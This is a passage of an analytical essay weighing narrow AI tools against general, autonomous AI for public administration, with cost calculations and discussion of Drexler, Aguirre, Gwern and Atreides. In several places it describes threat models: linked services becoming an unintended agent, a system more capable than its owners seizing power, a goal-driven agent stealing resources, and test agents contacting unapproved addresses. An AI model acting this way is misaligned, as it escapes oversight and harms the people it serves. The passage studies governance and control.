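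They also pointed out that much software acts without human approval. A car applies its stability control automatically because the driver would react too slowly. On this view, Google Maps leaves the driving to people because software could not yet drive, not because software is naturally limited to making recommendations.

Even a tool that only recommends can have large effects. The pseudonymous writer Gwern notes in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that drivers act on the directions they get, and that residents of Los Angeles and other cities have accused navigation apps of making traffic worse. The American citizenship database SAVE only supplied information, but some Texas counties cancelled voter registrations based on its results.

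Karnofsky's distinction is still useful, because a program without permission to cancel passes cannot cancel them. But the safety comes from the person who decides whether to act on the program's recommendations, and who needs enough time, knowledge and authority to reject them. As the recommendations get better and more complicated, fewer people will have all three.

### Drexler's many bounded services

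Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, worked out a more detailed alternative at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. He starts from what people want AI for, such as driving a car, proving a theorem or caring for a patient. None of these services needs every ability. A society does need a way to add new services as people request them, and AI can increasingly do the work of developing them. A society could then have AI for practically any task without a single system that does everything and pursues goals of its own.

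Curing cancer is his main example. A single agent with that goal might steal resources or kidnap people to experiment on. But biomedical research consists of many jobs, such as modelling cells, running experiments, comparing proposals and treating patients. Separate systems could do these jobs, and people would decide on funding, trials and treatment, as the law already requires. Developers could test each component alone, limit the information it receives, and have rival systems criticise its proposals.

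He also answers the worry about convincing but wrong advice. Developers can train an adviser to predict what would happen if someone chose each option, without rewarding it for getting its advice accepted. He concedes that competition may still favour systems whose messages are appealing rather than accurate.

In the tax experiment by Han and colleagues, language models wrote programs that had no goals or general abilities. This is a small example of the separation between developing a system and using it.

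In other respects the industry has not developed as Drexler expected. He thought broad abilities would come from combining many focused systems, and that a single general agent would need conceptual breakthroughs. Companies have since trained single models on enormous collections of text and sold the same model for translation, programming and tax questions. Customers often give the model a bounded task, which fits his picture, but it can do many others.

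He also writes that the "C" in his term "comprehensive AI services" is effectively the "G" in AGI, so his proposal still includes general AI, spread over many systems. Those systems could build a dangerous agent as one of their services. He expects somebody to build one unless others actively prevent it, but he thinks a society that already has advanced security and advisory services would be better placed to deal with it.

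### When separate services add up to a general system

Drexler sees no clear line between safe services and unsafe agents, and he warns that linked services could start to behave like an agent without anyone intending it. Suppose the invented city links one service that reads letters, one that applies the rules, one that makes payments and one that writes replies. These remain a set of tools if an official decides what happens to each case. But if a fifth program decides which service to call next and keeps going until the backlog is cleared, the city has built an agent from services that each looked harmless.

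Developers normally fix a model's parameters before releasing it, but this does not prevent the model from following a plan with many steps, because software around it can store notes and feed them back to it. In the British test of July 2026, some agents reused what earlier ones had left behind. Some supporters of narrow AI used to offer the reassurance that a model with fixed parameters could not follow such a plan because it forms no new memories.

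The link between services needs as much scrutiny as the services themselves. An office that buys each service separately could easily overlook that link, because no supplier is responsible for the whole system.

### Aguirre's three-part test

A simpler case for doing without general AI rests on the record of specialised technology. Machines that each do one job, such as cars and aeroplanes, have together transformed people's lives, and there is no sign that they are near their limit. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, speeds up medical research and doesn't need power or self-preservation to do so. People who argue this way usually concede that a well-behaved general system could do more, but reply that a good future doesn't have to be the best one conceivable.

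*Keep the Future Human* (2025) is by Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI. He proposes barring systems that combine autonomy (acting independently), generality (handling a broad range of tasks) and intelligence (being good at intellectual work), each at or above the level of the most capable people. He would allow other AI systems, including powerful ones, and calls them Tool AI.

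The first three examples in the table come from *Engineering the future*, a chapter of the essay. The ratings of the other three are judgements.

| System | Autonomous | General | Highly capable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program that bids in auctions | Yes | No | No |
| Small language model | No | Yes | No |
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | No | No | Yes |
| Rule engine for travel passes | No | No | No |
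| Leading language model that only copies facts from letters | No | Yes | Yes |
| The same model as an agent with internet access | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last two rows contain the same model and differ only in its permissions, so a regulator could not apply the test by examining the model alone. The last row also may not cross Aguirre's line, since he sets it at the best human performance and today's agents fall below that at some tasks. He asks for great care with systems that come close.

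A system that passes the test can still be harmful, which Aguirre illustrates by comparing a chainsaw with a pet tiger. *The Human Governance Problem* (Atreides, 2023) cites a case in which narrow drug-discovery software generated 40,000 potential chemical weapons in six hours after researchers reversed its toxicity setting. Aguirre would strictly limit which of these tools developers may release to the public. He answers with a "clear...maybe" when asked whether people can manage powerful tools in general.

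Aguirre also wants autonomous tools to come with a guarantee, which he defines as a stated probability of failure and a reason to believe it. This standard is demanding because an audit would need about three million cases without an error to rule out a failure rate of one in a million. He therefore favours mathematical proof, though he says it currently works only for fairly short programs and simple properties. Han and colleagues obtained proofs of this kind for tax functions, but the proofs showed that the functions matched a reference version, which is a weaker result than showing that they follow the law.

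Aguirre proposes enforcing the limits by capping the computing power that anyone may use to train or run an AI system. Few companies make the specialised chips, so governments could check compliance through those companies. Developers who combined all three properties in one system would be strictly liable for any harm it caused, while those who built more limited systems would get legal protection.

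The caps are an imperfect fit for the three-part test. Computing power is related to capability, but it doesn't measure autonomy, which depends heavily on the software and permissions around a model. Aguirre also expects companies to respond to caps by making smaller systems better. If they succeed, a cap that is safe today may be too loose in five years, and a government would have to keep lowering it over the objections of companies whose businesses rely on systems just below it.

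### What waiting costs

The most important claim in Aguirre's chapter is that waiting does less harm than rushing. If general AI has benefits that tools can't provide, people can still have them later, once someone can build it safely, but a catastrophe would be permanent.

A rough calculation shows what the claim depends on. Suppose general AI would bring a benefit of *B* a year, and waiting *T* years would lower the chance of a catastrophe from *p* to *q*. If the catastrophe would cost *C*, waiting is worthwhile when:

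(*p* − *q*) × *C* > *B* × *T*

If a catastrophe would be as bad as losing 1,000 years of general AI's benefits, a 20-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than 2 percentage points. If it would be only as bad as losing 100 years of benefits, the delay has to lower the risk by more than 20 points. People who consider extinction possible will put the loss from a catastrophe very high, and for them almost any reduction in risk justifies a long delay.

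But *q* has to be lower than *p*. If nobody learns how to build general AI safely during a 20-year delay, we lose 20 years of benefits and gain only those 20 years of safety. Waiting also fails if another country builds the system in the meantime. Aguirre says that almost everyone would still enjoy the rewards of general AI after a delay. This is too optimistic, because some people would die during the delay of diseases that general AI might have cured, though he does acknowledge that slower medical progress is a real drawback.

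For most public administration, *B* is small. Rule engines, registers and today's language models already cover much of the work, so a benefits office would lose little by waiting. The losses from waiting would be mostly in science and medicine, where nobody can predict what a general system would discover.

### Whether competition turns tools into agents

Gwern argues that tools will not stay tools, for two reasons. The first is economic. A person who checks each step slows the process down, and the delay matters more as the software gets faster. If people account for a share *h* of the time and software makes the rest *s* times as fast, the whole process speeds up by:

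1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*) / *s*)

If human checks take up a fraction *h* of the time a process needs, faster software can speed up the process by a factor of at most 1/*h*. For example, if checks take half the time at a firm that trades shares by computer, the firm can at most double its speed, and a rival that drops the checks will beat it.

People may also stop adding anything to what the software can do alone. In "advanced chess", players could consult programs during the game. At first grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the programs to catch blunders. Later the programs suggested the moves and people chose among them. According to Gwern, from about 2007 human mistakes, including misplaced mouse clicks, increasingly decided games.

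His second reason is that agents learn and reason better because they can choose what to look at next. An agent can look for a missing document, whereas a tool has to work with the data it receives. An agent can also imitate a tool by only answering questions, so in principle it should never do worse than one.

The tax tests give this some support, since GPT-6 did better when it could search the web, but its repaired program, a fixed procedure, did better still. Gwern's proof that an agent can always match a tool assumes that the agent learns when not to act, and the agents in the British test had not reliably learned that.

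Aguirre's argument has held up well as a forecast. When he wrote in March 2025, AI systems were still much weaker at acting on their own than at answering questions, but companies were calling 2025 the "year of the agent" and investing heavily. Agents as capable as those in the British test appeared within a year and a half.

The economic argument is much weaker for a public office. In the hypothetical housing office, judgement takes 1,050 of 1,900 hours, so automating everything else perfectly would make the work only 1.8 times as fast. A rival that dropped the judgement would be faster, but claimants could not switch to it because they have nowhere else to apply. The office does face pressure from budgets and backlogs, but a legislature can relieve it with money. Gwern accepts that laws and the fear of rare disasters can slow the adoption of agents, though he expects the pressure to adopt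 them to continue.

According to Aguirre, companies compete to build general AI because they want a large share of the roughly $100 trillion that the world economy produces each year, and governments compete because they fear that a rival will gain a decisive military advantage. He argues that the winner would not control the system, because a system more capable than its owners would take power rather than grant it. If both sides believe this, they have good reason to stop. But a government that thinks it can control the system will race anyway, and so will one that thinks its rival expects to control it.

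Drexler replies instead that strategy rewards quality more than speed, unlike missile guidance and share trading, where he expects people to hand decisions to software because speed matters. A system that can make excellent strategic decisions can also suggest excellent options, and leaders can choose among them without falling behind. He expects leaders to keep that authority because they have little to gain by giving it up.

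This is plausible for a five-year plan but less comforting for nuclear weapons, which he uses as an example. He notes that American planners have revised their nuclear strategy over decades, and that it provides for a swift and overwhelming counterstrike. People would have approved the plan without time pressure, but a sensor reading could still trigger its most terrible step within minutes. In 1983 the danger stayed limited because several human decisions remained between the alarm and a launch.

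### The claim that government has outgrown people

Atreides argues the opposite, that societies need general AI because governing them already exceeds human ability. Specialists learn more about increasingly narrow subjects, and problems arise in the gaps between their fields. When a subject is too complicated, people simplify it and fall back on biases. American import tariffs fill 4,334 pages, and a single bill in Congress can exceed 1,000. Hiring consultants only passes the problem to other people with the same limits. Atreides thinks narrow tools can't help, because they work by probability and understand nothing. A general AI could expand its own capacity to match the problem, study a whole system of laws at once and close its loopholes. He proposes using it as an adviser that makes no governing decisions.

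His best example is the Colorado River. Starting with an agreement in 1922, the south-western states have allocated 15 million acre-feet of its water a year, significantly more than it carries on average. (An acre-foot would cover an acre to a depth of one foot.) This is a serious failure, but not one of understanding, since anyone with the flow records can find it by subtraction. If the river carries 12 million acre-feet in a given year, cutting every share by a fifth would bring the total down to match. The difficulty is that each state would prefer the others to take the cut.

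The length of the tariff schedule is also weaker evidence than it seems. An importer of bicycles needs only the entry for bicycles, which a search program can find. Length becomes a problem when provisions interact, as they did in the British Nationality Act, but a rule engine can apply all of them at once. It can't decide whether the provisions make sense together, so that part of Atreides's argument still holds.

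He quotes the economist Friedrich Hayek's remark that no single mind is given all the facts about a society. A larger mind would not solve that problem, because much of the information is not written down. Atreides himself says that groups of people can achieve a kind of superintelligence if they work together in ways that reduce bias, which supports better committees as much as general AI.

He defines general AI as having consciousness, emotions and free will, and his own laboratory is preparing systems that he describes as general AI. He reports no test in which one of them gave a government better advice than people did. Language models can now summarise laws, write programs and compare options, though no one has shown that they are conscious. This undermines his claim that only conscious systems could do such work. Language models also give governments a less drastic option to try first.

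### Whether "general AI" means anything

Some critics reject the division between narrow and general AI. They argue that intelligence is always ability at particular tasks and that no system could be good at everything. They therefore consider general AI an empty concept, and conclude that a society can't decide to do without it because nobody can define it.

Writers on both sides give this objection some support because they define the same terms differently. Atreides's definition requires consciousness, which Aguirre's omits. Aguirre's requires independent action, which Drexler considers the one part of the classic idea of general AI that a society doesn't need. A treaty against "AGI" could therefore ban everything one signatory feared without restricting what another was building.

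A legal term can be useful even if some cases are unclear. A ban on vehicles in a park keeps out lorries even if nobody has decided whether it covers roller skates. Lawmakers could also avoid the term "general AI" and regulate properties that inspectors can check, such as whether a system may send messages, spend money or change its own software without approval. Those rules would be easier to enforce than a ban on general AI, though they would not cover a system that was dangerous because of the advice it gave.

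### Designing a new policy

Registers and rule engines apply a policy that somebody has already chosen. Three other jobs of government seem to need more than these tools can do, and the first is designing the policy.

Narrow tools can do part of it. Suppose the invented city considers lowering the age for free bus travel from 65 to 63. Its register lists 9,000 residents aged 63 or 64. If 60 per cent of them took a pass, and each pass cost the city €200 a year, the change would cost:

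9,000 × 0.6 × €200 = €1,080,000

Officials can count the people eligible for a bus pass with a database query and estimate how many will claim one from past take-up. For a more complicated benefit, a rule engine can calculate every household's entitlement under the old and new rules and list who gains and loses. None of these tools will identify running more buses as an alternative, or flag that the people who most need a pass live where no bus goes.

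People can design policy with narrow tools, as they always have, because officials, residents and researchers come up with ideas without AI. A supervised general-purpose model can widen the search for ideas by collecting proposals from other countries and finding objections in thousands of consultation responses. It can also draft the text. The British and Dutch tests had encouraging results for sorting responses and mixed results for drafting rules, but neither measured whether the resulting policy was better.

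Drexler's menu of options, each with its costs and risks, is a sensible form for such help. But the summary of an option may leave out the drawback that people would care about most. Gwern credits the researcher Stuart Armstrong with this point. GPT-4o's summaries of American food aid manuals had a similar fault. An official who chooses from the menu should therefore look for what is missing, preferably with help from the people the policy would affect.

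### Responding to a crisis

A crisis can bring too many cases, as the pandemic did for American unemployment agencies. It can also bring cases of a new kind. If claims to the invented housing office tripled and the mix stayed the same, the work would rise from 1,900 to 5,700 hours. The office could have a language model read the documents, with officials confirming the facts. Or it could suspend the rule on "living as a couple" for the emergency, which we assume would turn two-thirds of the judgement cases into routine ones.

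| Response | Staff hours |
|---|---|
| No change | 5,700 |
| Language model reads documents | 4,620 |
| Rule suspended | 3,647 |
| Both | 2,567 |

Changing the rule saves nearly twice as many hours as using the language model. It also pays some couples more than the normal law would allow, so the decision belongs to a legislature or a minister rather than the office.

A new kind of case is harder, because somebody has to write new rules within days. A language model can write the code quickly, but the office has to test it before relying on it, as with the tax programs. The slow part would be agreeing on what the emergency rule says and on enough test cases to check the code. An office could save time by preparing for several kinds of emergency in advance, which needs no AI.

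Drexler thinks that events requiring a sudden and completely unplanned change of strategy will be rare, but he gives no evidence for this. The pandemic surprised most governments but developed over weeks, which gave people time to decide, even if many decided badly. Attacks by AI agents may leave less time. In the British test, a narrow tool, such as a fixed rule that cut an agent's connection when it contacted an unapproved address, could have acted in seconds instead of days. A general-purpose model would be more useful for working out afterwards what the agents had done, because the records are long and nobody knows in advance what to look for.

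### Negotiating

An algorithm can sometimes replace a negotiation. The deferred acceptance algorithm, for example, assigns school places without bargaining because the city has already set the priorities. But in most disputes between governments, the sides have not agreed on priorities, and each has good reason to hide what it would accept.

Atreides expects general AI to help peoples who find each other incomprehensible to negotiate, because two systems, each familiar with its own country's culture, could share their knowledge directly and without loss. Misunderstanding causes some conflicts, and better translation would help with those, but negotiators also disagree when they understand each other perfectly.

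Suppose a farming state would give up some of its river water for at least $40 million, and a state with growing cities would pay up to $60 million. Any price in between leaves both better off. If their systems shared everything, they would find a deal. But the states would still have to divide the $20 million gain, so each would want its own system to hide its limit.

A much simpler tool could find the same deal. Each state secretly gives its limit to a neutral program. If the limits overlap, the program sets the price halfway between them, here at $50 million. Otherwise, it reports no deal. Unlike deferred acceptance, this method rewards lying. If the farming state claims that its limit is $55 million, the price rises to $57.5 million. If it claims more than $60 million, it loses a deal that would have benefited both states. A more intelligent system on each side would be better at guessing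 how far it could exaggerate, but that would not necessarily lead to more agreements.

Real negotiations cover many issues at once, in long documents and several languages. A general-purpose model could translate the drafts, find clauses that conflict and suggest trades, such as accepting less water in dry years in return for more in wet ones. Negotiators can check most of this work before they use it. There is little reason to let the model send offers itself, because the other side may treat an offer as a commitment, and only people with the authority to commit a state can decide what it should give up.
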